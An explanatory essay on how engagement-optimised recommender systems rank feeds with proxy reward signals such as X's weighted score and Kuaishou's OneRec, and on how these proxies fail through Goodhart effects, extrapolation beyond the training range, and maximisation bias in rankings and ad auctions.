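# Proxy reward signals pushed beyond their training range in engagement-optimised recommender systems

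## How a feed is ranked and what its reward signals measure

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos, songs or products to show each user, and in what order. Elaine Rich built the first one, a book adviser called Grundy, in 1979. Readers answered a few questions, and the program sorted them into stereotypes. Today's feeds mostly replace the questions with records of behaviour, such as what people clicked, liked, shared or watched to the end.

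Nobody directly observes *user value*, which is what a recommendation was worth to the person who received it. An engagement-optimised recommender therefore maximises a *proxy reward*, a measurable signal such as a click or a minute of watch time that stands in for user value. The system has to rank items before the user has clicked on anything, so it uses predictions of the signal as its reward. These predictions come from a *reward model*, which engineers fit to past behaviour. The model is reliable, at best, inside its training range, meaning the users, items, lists and amounts of use for which the data hold enough examples to fit it. An optimiser that searches for the highest predictions can easily end up outside that range, and how it gets there depends on how the system turns predictions into a feed.

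### From request to candidates to predictions

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its code. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system first retrieves a small pool of candidate posts, because the platform holds far more than any model could examine in the time available (X, 2026). Some candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows. The rest come from a search over everyone else's posts. One neural network turns the user's features and recent history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the largest totals. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts.

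A few thousand candidate posts enter this process, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post by JOPR, who traced the code with the help of an AI tool. For each one, a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, takes in the user's history and the post and outputs a probability for every action the user might take, such as liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching, blocking or reporting. JOPR counts about sixty outputs, some of which are amounts, including the number of seconds the user will spend on the post.

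X built this model so that no information passes between candidate posts. The predictions for a post depend only on the user and the post, so they stay consistent from one request to the next and the system can store and reuse them. However, people read posts in a list, and because the model scores each post separately, the seventh near-identical joke in a row gets the same predicted chance of a like as it would in first place.

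### The weighted score

The system then folds the predictions into a single number. For user $u$ and item $i$, with $a$ running over the possible actions,

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a w_a \cdot P(a \mid u,i)$$

where $P(a \mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability of the action and $w_a$ is a weight that the platform sets. Actions that the platform takes as signs of dislike carry negative weights.

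X released its working weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists 0.4 for a click on the post, 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for a report. JOPR adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. The table applies some of these weights to one invented user and two invented posts, a guide to fixing a bicycle brake (post A) and a jibe at cyclists (post B).

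| Predicted reaction | Weight | Post A | Adds to A's score | Post B | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 20 s | 0.080 | 25 s | 0.100 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.043 | 0.004 | −0.173 |
| **Score** | | | **0.177** | | **0.307** |

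The jibe (post B) ranks first, although this user is two and a half times as likely to like the guide and four times as likely to dismiss the jibe. Its lead comes entirely from predicted replies, so the ranking is sensitive to errors in that prediction. If the true chance of a reply to post B is 0.03 and the model has predicted 0.06, the correct score for B is 0.157 and the guide should rank first.

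The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of events. Some readers of the August code divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a comment the next day explaining that a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the ranking at all. At exactly a thousand to one, the average report term is a little under half the size of the average like term. Large weights on rare actions also magnify small prediction errors. If the model overstates the chance of a copied link by one percentage point, the post's score rises by 0.2, more than the brake guide's entire score.

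The scores have no unit either. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* when Twitter first published its formula in 2023. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but he wrote that this did not mean two to four times the reach. Only the order of scores matters, so only the ratios between weights matter. Those ratios shift often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial tally by Mick, the "not interested" penalty fell from about 86 likes in August to about 79 in a later release. Its weight grew from −43.2 to −55.72, but the weight on a like rose proportionally more, to 0.708.

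X adjusts the weighted sums before it sets the final order. It lowers the score of each further post by the same author, so that the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. If the jibe came from such an account, its score would drop to 0.230 and still beat the guide's. A last re-ranking step gives up some score to make neighbouring posts less alike. These steps partly correct the problems caused by scoring posts one at a time, but they use fixed rules and do not predict how a user will react to a list. According to JOPR, ranking passes on 50 posts and the user sees 35. The extra posts are included because later visibility checks for spam, violence and the like remove some. Outsiders cannot reproduce the result exactly because X withholds the systems that predict whether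 a post breaks its rules, as reported in Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

### Reactions exist only for what the user saw

The system logs what users do with each post in their feeds, and engineers fit the next model's predictions to these logs. The rule that decides what each user sees is called a *policy*, and the one running when the data was collected is the *logging policy*. The logs only record how people responded to posts that the logging policy chose, since a user cannot like a post that never appeared. This limitation is called *exposure bias*.

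Suppose a video app has shown woodworking clips only to people who had already watched several, and 12% of them pressed like. That figure is accurate for those viewers. For everyone else, the model has to extrapolate from whatever they have in common with those viewers, and the logs contain no data to check its predictions. More data from the same policy would make the estimate for those viewers more precise but would not improve the predictions for everyone else.

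Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, ran into this problem when it trained a new recommender on the output of its old one. *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) found that a model which learns only from items users were shown cannot do better than the system that chose them. X's code includes a small correction. In one slot out of 35, the ranker can lift a post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. X presents this as help for new authors, but it also yields reactions to posts that few users would have seen if the feed were sorted by score.

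### Sorting by a signal and training on it

X's feed sorts by a learned signal, which is the older of the two ways a platform can optimise one. The reward model stays fixed while the ranker scores the candidates and picks the top ones. Even a badly wrong prediction can do harm only if retrieval put the item in the candidate pool, and the optimisation pressure on the signal grows with the size of that pool.

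The other way is to train the policy to produce items that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning, in which the policy makes a choice and receives a reward, and training makes high-reward choices more probable. According to the OneRec Team, reinforcement learning had only limited effect in older recommenders, which were built as chains of separate stages. It fits much better with a newer design, the generative recommender, which has no candidate pool and generates its recommendation as a language model generates a sentence.

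An app with billions of videos cannot give each one its own word in the model's vocabulary, so OneRec gives each video a short code. An algorithm first sorts all videos into 8,192 clusters by content and by which users watch them, and the cluster's number becomes the first part of the code. It then subtracts the cluster's centre from the video's representation, sorts what remains into another 8,192 clusters for the second part, and repeats this for the third. Similar videos therefore have codes that begin the same way. The recommender takes in a user's history and generates the three parts of a code, each conditional on the parts before it. With 8,192 options at each step, there are about 550 billion possible codes, far more than there are videos, and some of the codes the model generates belong to no video. Training includes a separate reward for generating valid codes.

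OneRec first learns by imitation, predicting the codes of videos that the old system showed. Then reinforcement learning starts. For a sampled user the current policy generates a group of videos, 512 in the production set-up, and the reward model gives each a reward $r_i$. Training converts the reward into an *advantage*, which measures how the video did against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

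If a group of four videos has rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the mean is 0.35, the standard deviation is 0.15, and the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The update makes the last video more probable for this user and the others less probable, and a cap limits how far one update can move a probability. The policy then generates again. No user takes part in this loop because all the rewards come from the reward model. If the 0.6 is a mistake, training reinforces that video just as it would a good one, and because the policy generalises, it also becomes more likely to generate similar videos.

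The OneRec Team compute the reward with a neural network, trained on several engagement signals at once, that outputs one combined score per user and video. They prefer this to a hand-weighted sum because they regard fusion weights as hard to tune manually and unable to reflect differences between people. The network's labels are still users' reactions, and users react only to videos they have seen, while the policy generates videos that the old system may never have shown to that user. The team also keep training the policy to imitate logged videos during reinforcement learning, which tends to limit this mismatch, and they rely on it to keep the model stable.

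Kuaishou also combines the two approaches. The trained policy generates a few hundred videos and the reward model then selects among them, so the same signal affects the result twice.

### The prediction gap and the value gap

One problem with a high score is that the predicted engagement may not happen. Suppose someone buys a pram as a present for a colleague. For the next month, a shop's recommender predicts a strong chance of clicks on baby clothes and bottles, but the buyer doesn't click on them. This difference between predicted and actual engagement is a *prediction gap*. Somebody can detect it by comparing the predictions with the logged clicks, but only if the system has displayed the items.

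Suppose a feed predicts that a user will stop for forty seconds at footage of a car crash. The user does, but later wishes they had not seen it. The prediction was correct, but the feed was wrong to treat the user's attention as a sign that the footage was worthwhile. This is a *value gap*, the difference between how much value engagement suggests a user got and how much they actually got. Narayanan had such cases in mind when he welcomed the apparent absence of pausing from Twitter's 2023 formula. He argued that rewarding pauses would amplify content that people "can't help rubbernecking" even if they would never repost it. X's 2026 weights do count viewing time, second by second. YouTube tried to close a value gap when it replaced clicks with watch time, which is also a proxy reward.

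Write $\hat e$ for predicted engagement, $e$ for actual engagement, $v$ for user value and $f(e)$ for the value that a given amount of engagement suggests. The total error of the signal then splits in two:

$$f(\hat e) - v = \underbrace{f(\hat e) - f(e)}_{\text{from the prediction gap}} + \underbrace{f(e) - v}_{\text{value gap}}$$

Better models and more data shrink the first term but not the second. They may even leave the user worse off, since a feed that more accurately predicts which posts people will stare at, such as car crashes, will show more of them. The two terms are hard to separate in practice because $v$ has no agreed measure. The OneRec Team find that the objectives behind a "good" recommendation are poorly defined in their field, and they count hundreds of competing goals at Kuaishou alone.

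Platforms settle most of these questions with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old policy or a new one and compare what the two groups do. Kuaishou tested OneRec on 5% of its traffic for a week, with time spent in the app and a seven-day measure of continued use as the main outcomes. At that scale, the test is sensitive enough that the company treats a 0.1% change in time spent as statistically significant.

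An A/B test records actual engagement, so it works well for measuring the prediction gap. If the reward model predicted 5% more watch time and the test group watched 1% more, the model overestimated the gain by four percentage points. But the result is an average, so a gain among most users can hide a large prediction error among a few. The test is much less useful for measuring the value gap, because time in the app would rise if the recommendations had improved, but also if people found it harder to stop. Whether users return over seven days is a somewhat better guide than minutes watched, but it is still a measure of behaviour, and a week is a short time for a habit to form or for a user to tire of one. A test on 5% of traffic also gives video creators little reason yet to adapt to the new policy, because most of the audience is still on the old one.

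The most direct way to find out what users value is to ask them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* collected, for each participant, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten latest from accounts the person followed. Each participant then answered questions about both sets, with the tweets in random order.

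## What it means for a reward signal to leave its training range

The participants in that study judged tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked for them at the time. Their answers can't be used to infer what would happen if Twitter optimised engagement much harder, because it would then show different tweets, in different combinations, to people whose habits had changed in response. A reward signal leaves its training range when the optimiser produces cases that are too rare in its training data. A case can be one item, one visit or several months of use, and a feed can be inside the range at one level and far outside it at another.

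### Items, lists and habits

At the item level, each case pairs one user with one item. The woodworking clips were inside the training range for their regular viewers but outside it for most other people.

At the list level, a case is everything a user sees in one visit, in order. If the logging policy mixes subjects, the logs contain many reactions to a football clip shown after a recipe but hardly any to the fifteenth football clip in a row. A model like X's cannot distinguish between these two situations.

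At the habit level, a case is how much someone uses the system over months. If almost all the training data come from people who watch for less than half an hour a day, a person who watches for four hours a day is outside the training range, even if the clips they watch are ordinary.

| What the feed does | Item | List | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips one clip on an unfamiliar subject into a normal visit | outside | inside | inside |
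| Shows a football fan forty football clips in a row, once | inside | outside | inside |
| Serves a normal half-hour mix eight times a day for months | inside | inside | outside |

Small changes in how users respond to each clip can add up to large changes in whole visits. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of leaving after each clip, and a new ranking made entirely of familiar clips cuts this to 5%. The average visit grows from 10 clips to 20, but the share of visits that run past 60 clips grows from about 18 in 10,000 to about 460 in 10,000. An engineer comparing the old and new feeds clip by clip would see little difference.

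Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalise this idea in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, which for a recommender would be the logging policy, and its *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy brings about each combination of situation and action over time. A signal counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy visits, though elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. They call it *reward hacking* when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. Because the occupancy measure includes the situations a policy leads to, it captures the longer visits in the example above, which a comparison of single choices would miss.

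One test case is a traffic simulator in which the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. When the simulated cars drive much as people do, higher speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. The definition excludes signals that never tracked the goal, such as its exact opposite. A system that maximised that signal would do badly, but not because a working proxy had broken down.

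### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal.

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Some of the posts with the highest predicted click rates are there because the model happened to overrate them. This is the source of maximisation bias.
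- *Extremal*: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds.
- *Causal*: somebody intervenes to raise the proxy, and the intervention itself breaks the link. If the people who comment most are those who enjoy a site most, prompting everyone to comment will produce comments without the enjoyment.
- *Adversarial*: other people with goals of their own exploit the proxy, as when creators learn that replies earn reach and write posts to start quarrels.

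The regressional and extremal variants need only selection, while the causal one needs an intervention. A recommender does both, since it selects posts and, over months, changes what people are used to. As optimisation gets stronger, the variants tend to appear in an order that *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, gives as regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. The paper warns that extremal failure often comes with little or no notice, because weak optimisation may never reach the region where the proxy breaks.

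Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to extremal failure, one of which is *model insufficiency*. Here, the learned relationship between proxy and goal is approximately accurate in the initial region but fails when selection moves the system away from that region. The true relationship may be the same everywhere, but the learned version was too simple, because there were too few observations or because somebody preferred a simpler measure. A typical case is a low-degree polynomial that omits higher-order terms that are tiny within the observed data and large beyond it.

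In a *change in regime*, the learned relationship is correct for the observed region and a different one holds elsewhere. In their simplest version, with proxy $M$, goal $G$ and a boundary $a$,

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{where } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{where } M > a \end{cases}$$

One example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. In those winds, the same reading goes with much more damage than it does within the gauge's range.

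Noise differs from either route because, if it and the goal are independent and normally distributed, the expected goal keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. With equal variance in the two, the expected goal rises half a point for each extra point of proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this result to interpret an experiment with language models. Researchers optimised a model's answers against a learned reward model, while a fixed "gold" model stood in for human judges. The gold score rose and then fell. Since noise of this kind cannot cause a fall, the paper attributes most of the decline to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may rate a very long answer highly even though the extra length no longer helps.

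The inference depends on well-behaved noise. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case in which the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligibly so, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting for the proxy then drives the expected goal down to its minimum. Watch time could behave like this if the longest viewing times in the logs came from people who had fallen asleep with autoplay on. The proxy would fail at extreme values that were already in the logs, so an engineer could find the problem by examining the longest sessions, without changing the feed.

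### A straight line fitted to thirty minutes

Suppose that watching for $w$ minutes a day gives a user the value

$$v(w) = w - \frac{w^2}{80}$$

The first minutes are worth almost one unit each and later ones less. Value peaks at 40 minutes, and beyond 80 the user would have been better off not opening the app. Suppose also that the logs cover 0 to 30 minutes evenly and that the platform, unlike any real one, can record $v$ exactly. An engineer who fits a straight line to these logs gets

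$$\hat v(w) = 1.875 + 0.625\,w$$

The line fits the logs closely. It explains about 98% of the variance of $v$, leaving 0.70 of 30 unexplained, and its error is at most 1.875 between 0 and 30 minutes. But each extra minute adds 0.625 to the prediction, so an optimiser that maximises the line will add minutes for as long as the user keeps watching.

| Minutes a day | Line predicts | True value | |
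|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11.3 | 12.2 | middle of the logs |
| 30 | 20.6 | 18.8 | edge of the logs |
| 40 | 26.9 | 20.0 | true value peaks |
| 50 | 33.1 | 18.8 | no better than 30 minutes |
| 67 | 43.8 | 10.9 | below the logged average of 11.25 |
| 80 | 51.9 | 0 | no better than not watching |
| 120 | 76.9 | −60.0 | |

Leaving the training range does no harm at first. Between 30 and 40 minutes the line overstates the user's gain, but the user does gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "over-optimisation" to mean a regime in which raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward, and in that sense it begins at 40 minutes. Reward hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, begins later, at about 66 minutes, where the user drops below the average value in the logs. Between those two points, a platform would be over-optimising but could still claim that its users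 were better off than before.

The error here lies entirely in the gap between watch time and the value it stands in for, so neither perfect forecasts of watch time nor an A/B test that measures it would reveal the problem.

The 98% describes only the region the logs cover, so it doesn't show that the proxy is reliable beyond it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports the same pattern in simulated environments, where systems trained on a proxy did worse on the true goal even though the proxy and the goal had a strong positive correlation. The correlation was lower after training than early on but still high, and it was negative in only one of the four environments tested, a traffic simulation. Conversely, the goal can keep improving when the correlation is weak. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that when the goal and the error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more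 than the error, the correlation among the highest-scoring cases shrinks to zero while the expected goal keeps rising.

Whether the engineer could have avoided the mistake depends on which of Manheim and Garrabrant's causes produced it. The example as described is a case of model insufficiency. The same curve holds at every number of minutes, so a quadratic fitted to exact data would recover it and correctly forecast −60. Real reports of value would be noisy. If their standard deviation around the curve were 10, the standard error of the curvature term estimated from 100 reports would be about 0.015. The term itself is only 0.0125, so the straight line would look adequate. With 10,000 reports the engineer would see the bend clearly, but the forecast for 120 minutes would still have a standard error of about 16.

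In another version of the example, the straight line is exactly right up to 60 minutes, after which viewing starts to cut into the user's sleep and value collapses. This is a change in regime. A million reports from people who watch for less than half an hour would not reveal it, and a more flexible model would not help. Predicting the collapse would require data from people who watch for more than an hour, or knowledge of how viewing affects sleep.

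### Proxies that are wrong on ordinary items

Extremal failure requires a proxy that tracked its goal inside the training range. Many complaints about engagement instead concern the gap between engagement and value on ordinary items. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) warn in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that this gap is potentially large, and their argument does not depend on extreme optimisation.

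Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, built a model in which this gap alone causes the harm. On each visit a user sees two items and either picks one or leaves. Popular items have a base value of 1 for everyone. Niche items have a high base value for a small fraction $p$ of users and −1 for the rest, with the high value set at $(1-p)/p$ so that the average is zero. If $p$ is 1%, one user in a hundred values niche items at 99. The model adds a random amount to these values, different for each item and visit, and the user takes the best option. Engagement is the share of visits on which the user picks something.

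The platform doesn't know which users are the enthusiasts. Besbes and colleagues prove that when $p$ is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item. With two popular items on offer, a user picks one on 84% of visits. If the platform swaps one of them for a niche item, that falls to 76% for users who dislike the niche. For an enthusiast, it rises only to nearly 100%, because a click counts the same whether the item is tolerable or a favourite. The value of the enthusiast's visit rises from about 2 to about 99.

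An alternative to the popular-only policy starts by showing each user one popular and one niche item, and goes back to popular items when the user's choices suggest no special taste for the niche. When enthusiasts are very rare, passing over the niche item once is enough to end the trial. If the platform optimises only for the present visit, the trial reduces engagement by 10.6%. If it discounts the future by 1% per visit, the loss drops to 0.12%, and average utility is 53.4% higher than under the popular-only policy.

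The 53.4% is the limit as $p$ approaches zero, where the whole gain goes to a tiny group whose assumed enjoyment is extremely high, so I would not read it as an estimate for any real feed. The same pattern appeared in simulations with smoother distributions of taste and no prior knowledge of users' values, but only where strong niche tastes were rare enough. The model also leaves out satiation and people with internal conflicts, such as someone who wants to stop watching but doesn't.

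Engagement and value don't always conflict over popular items, either. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, models a recommender that falls back on a popular default whenever it can't identify a viewer's best title. As the recommender improves, viewers with less common tastes move from the default to the titles they like best, and engagement rises. I think the two models differ mainly in that accuracy improves without any sacrifice in the Netflix model, whereas the platform in Besbes and colleagues' model has to show a worse list on the first visit to get information.

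The popular-only policy never leaves its training range. It shows items whose appeal the platform knows exactly, and it predicts engagement correctly. But because it stays within that range, it never collects the data that would identify the enthusiasts. In the watch-time example the platform should have stayed closer to 30 minutes, whereas here it has to show people items that its data do not yet cover.

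Some proxies fall between these cases. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and limits on attention and screen space cap the sum of their squares at 100. The designers put only revenue and quality into the proxy, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being extremely hard. Optimisation raises overall utility at first, but utility then levels off and falls quickly as further gains in revenue and quality start to reduce diversity and well-being. With all four balanced at 5, total utility would be 20. Maximising the proxy raises revenue and quality to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of about 14. The proxy was incomplete from the start, but it tracked the goal until attention and screen space ran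 short, so I would count this as extremal failure through a change in regime.

### Clickbait, new formats and heavy users

Most failures can be classified by whether someone could have found them by studying the logged cases more closely, without showing anyone anything new. If so, the proxy was already wrong inside its training range.

When clickbait was already common in the logs, the model has plenty of examples and predicts the clicks accurately. But those clicks never reflected value, as a survey of the people who clicked would have shown. A ranker that promotes this clickbait is exploiting a gap between clicks and value that already existed within the training range, so the failure isn't extremal. It would still count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if clicks and value correlated across the logs as a whole and users ended up worse off than under the old policy.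 Their definition is wider because it compares outcomes, regardless of where the error was. If the ranker fills whole visits with clickbait, the feed may leave the training range. The logs may hold thousands of reactions to one misleading headline among ordinary posts and none to thirty in a row, in which case the feed is inside the range at the item level but outside it at the list level.

Suppose an app for clips of up to one minute introduces ten-minute videos. In the old logs people typically watched 80% of a clip, so the model predicts eight minutes for a long video, but most viewers leave after ninety seconds. The prediction is out of range at the item level and badly wrong, but it is an ordinary failure of generalisation as long as the videos appear because the company decided to launch them. It becomes extremal failure when the ranker fills the feed with long videos because of those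 inflated predictions, since optimisation is then taking users outside the training range. The platform can see this prediction gap in its own logs within days, but it would have had no such warning of the losses in the watch-time example.

A large platform may have many thousands of users who watch for six hours a day, so the model can predict their next click as well as anyone's. Six hours is therefore inside the training range for engagement, but it may be outside the range for value if nobody has asked these users whether the time was worth it. Even if they have been asked, people who have always watched for six hours may be convalescing or working night shifts with little to do, so what they get out of it is poor evidence about someone whose use the feed has raised from forty minutes. Manheim and Garrabrant would call the error of generalising from the first group to the second causal,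 because the platform has changed the amount of use itself and is relying on a pattern it found among people who chose that amount for other reasons. The distinction between a range for engagement and a range for value is more helpful here than the three levels.

### When almost every point is new

A sceptic can object that "out of range" means little for a modern recommender. The system may use hundreds of numbers to describe a user and a video together, so almost every combination is new.

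In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) count a new example as inside the data if it lies within the *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains every training example. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ training examples, which is 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. Real test images also rarely fell inside the hull. When they represented each image by 30 of the numbers a trained network computes for it, 14% of the test images were inside for one standard collection, 1% for another and none for a third. Models still classify such images very well, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside the hull does not indicate how well a model will perform.

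I accept that conclusion, but it counts against using the hull to define range more than against the idea of a range. The hull only separates points inside it from points outside, and distance matters too. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) measured how far the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, lie from the training hull. All of them were outside it, but none was very far out, with the furthest at a distance of about 27% of the hull's diameter.

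A more useful test is whether anyone has measured the model's error on similar cases. Engineers commonly hold out a random part of the logs, fit the model to the rest and compare its predictions with the held-out data. Nearly every held-out case lies outside the convex hull of the training data, so this check does measure performance on new cases. But it covers only the kinds of case that the logging policy produces, in roughly the proportions in which it produces them. A new ranking stays in range to the extent that the old one would have produced the same situations reasonably often. Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy measure captures this, and statistical tests of overlap try to estimate it.

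The boundary of the training range is somewhat vague, because someone has to decide which cases count as similar, how many are enough and how large an error is acceptable, and two competent engineers could decide differently. These decisions are hardest at the item level, where hundreds of features might matter. At the habit level, the main quantity is a single number, and 120 minutes is clearly far from 30. The problem there is a shortage of data, since each case takes months to observe.

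The check on set-aside data has another weakness, even when nobody disputes the boundary. It measures the average error for a kind of post, but a ranker picks the individual posts of that kind with the highest predictions.

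## Why the highest-scoring items are overestimated

A model whose errors average zero on held-out data can still overestimate the posts that a ranker puts first. Suppose the prediction $p$ for each post is its true appeal $v$ plus random noise $n$, where $v$ and $n$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. The noise averages out across all posts, so the average error on held-out data is zero. But a post usually reaches the top partly because it is good and partly because its noise is high.

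### Picking the best of many noisy predictions

The variances add up, so $p$ has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. Value and noise contribute equally to that variance, so somebody who knows only the prediction should attribute half of it to each:

$$E[v \mid p] = E[n \mid p] = \frac{p}{2}$$

Suppose each item's predicted value is its true value plus noise, and that the true values and noise are all independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Let $m_N$ be the average of the highest of $N$ such draws. The highest of $N$ predictions is then $\sqrt2\,m_N$ on average. Half of that is noise, so the ranker overestimates its top item by $m_N/\sqrt2$ on average. This is called *maximisation bias*.

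| Candidates | Highest prediction | True value of that post | Overestimate | True value of the best post in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

A larger pool still gives the user a better post. But a team that enlarged its pool from 100 candidates to 1,000 without changing the model would expect a gain of 1.04 and get 0.52.

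This overestimation can occur even when all 1,000 posts are within the training range, and more data about them would reduce both the noise and the bias. But some predictions are noisier than others. Suppose half of the posts have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other half have noise with a standard deviation of 2. The ranker will nearly always pick from the noisier half, where the highest prediction averages 6.8 but that post is worth only about 1.4. The top post in the less noisy half has a prediction of 3.4 but is worth about 2.7. Since predictions are usually noisier where data are thin, noise alone can pull a feed towards the edge of its training range.

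Economists and statisticians call this effect the *winner's curse*. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, distinguishes two quantities with that name. The first is the winner's estimated value minus its true value, and in the row for 100 candidates the difference is 1.77. The second is the winner's estimated value minus the true value of the best available option, and there the difference is 1.04. A platform forecasting the effect of a launch needs the first quantity.

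The winner's curse applies to A/B tests as well as to posts. If a company tests ten new rankings, and both their true effects and the measurement noise have a standard deviation of 0.1% of time spent, the ranking that tests best will have, on average, a measured gain of about 0.22% and a true gain of about 0.11%.

### Overestimated clicks in advertising

Maximisation bias is more expensive in advertising. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) studies companies that buy advertising space in automated auctions on behalf of many advertisers. Such a company predicts a click rate for every ad it could show, picks the ads with the highest predictions and uses those predictions to set its bids. If the predictions are too high, the company bids too much and may overcharge the advertisers.

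Their flowchart has three steps. A model predicts a click rate for every candidate, the system keeps the top share $\alpha$, and the researchers then measure the calibration error on the ads that it kept:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{\text{predicted clicks}}{\text{actual clicks}} - 1$$

Two ads that both have a true click rate of 50% illustrate the problem. For each ad, the model independently predicts either 60% or 40% with equal probability, so its predictions are right on average. The ad with the higher prediction wins, and in three cases out of four at least one ad is predicted at 60%. The average prediction for the winner is therefore $0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.55$, or 55%, although its true rate is 50%.

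The model in this example is unbiased for each ad but not calibrated, since ads with a prediction of 60% get clicks only 50% of the time. If an engineer adjusted the predictions until ads with any given prediction got clicks at that rate, picking by score would no longer cause an overestimate. In the normal example, this would mean halving every prediction.

Fan and colleagues estimate the size of the adjustment without needing any clicks on the candidates. They train the model twice from different random starting points and measure how far the two versions disagree about recent candidates. If $\hat\sigma_f^2$ is the variance due to retraining and $\hat\sigma_{\hat Y}^2$ the total variance of the predictions across ads, they compute

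$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{\hat\sigma_f^2}{\hat\sigma_{\hat Y}^2}$$

and move every prediction towards the average, keeping only a fraction $\lambda$ of its distance. (For click rates they do this on the log-odds scale.) In the normal example the noise has a variance of 1 out of a total of 2, so $\lambda$ is one half. The top prediction among 1,000 candidates falls from 4.58 to 2.29, which is what the post is really worth on average. The method doubles the cost of training but adds nothing to the cost of serving ads.

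They tested the new adjustment on 15 million records from Criteo's public ad-click dataset, using a recommendation model released by Meta. Because real candidate pools contain more weak ads than the training data, they removed some of the test ads that a separate model predicted were likely to be clicked. Without correction, the recommendation model overestimated clicks by 3.23% among the top 2% of ads and by 3.94% among the top 10%. Four standard calibration methods, fitted to logged clicks, left errors of 1.6% to 2.3%. Adding the new adjustment to these methods reduced the errors to between 0.9% and 1.6%. Used alone, the adjustment overcorrected, underestimating clicks by about half a percent, and its results varied more from run to run.

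These errors are modest, and the thinned-out test set only imitates a real candidate pool. Fan and colleagues also assume that ads with the same features have the same click rate inside and outside the training data, so their study covers errors from noise and thin data but not from a change in how users respond. Two versions of a model trained on the same records will share any mistake that comes from those records, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

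Moving all predictions towards the average by the same fraction does not change their order, so it would not change a feed that sorts by a single prediction, but it might change one that adds up several. In the example of X's scoring formula, the brake guide and the jibe at cyclists have predicted reply rates of 1% and 6%. If the average reply rate is 2% and noise accounts for 60% of the variance in reply predictions, keeping 40% of each post's distance from the average gives reply rates of 1.6% and 3.6%. With the other predictions unchanged, the guide scores 0.207 and the jibe 0.187, so the guide now ranks first.

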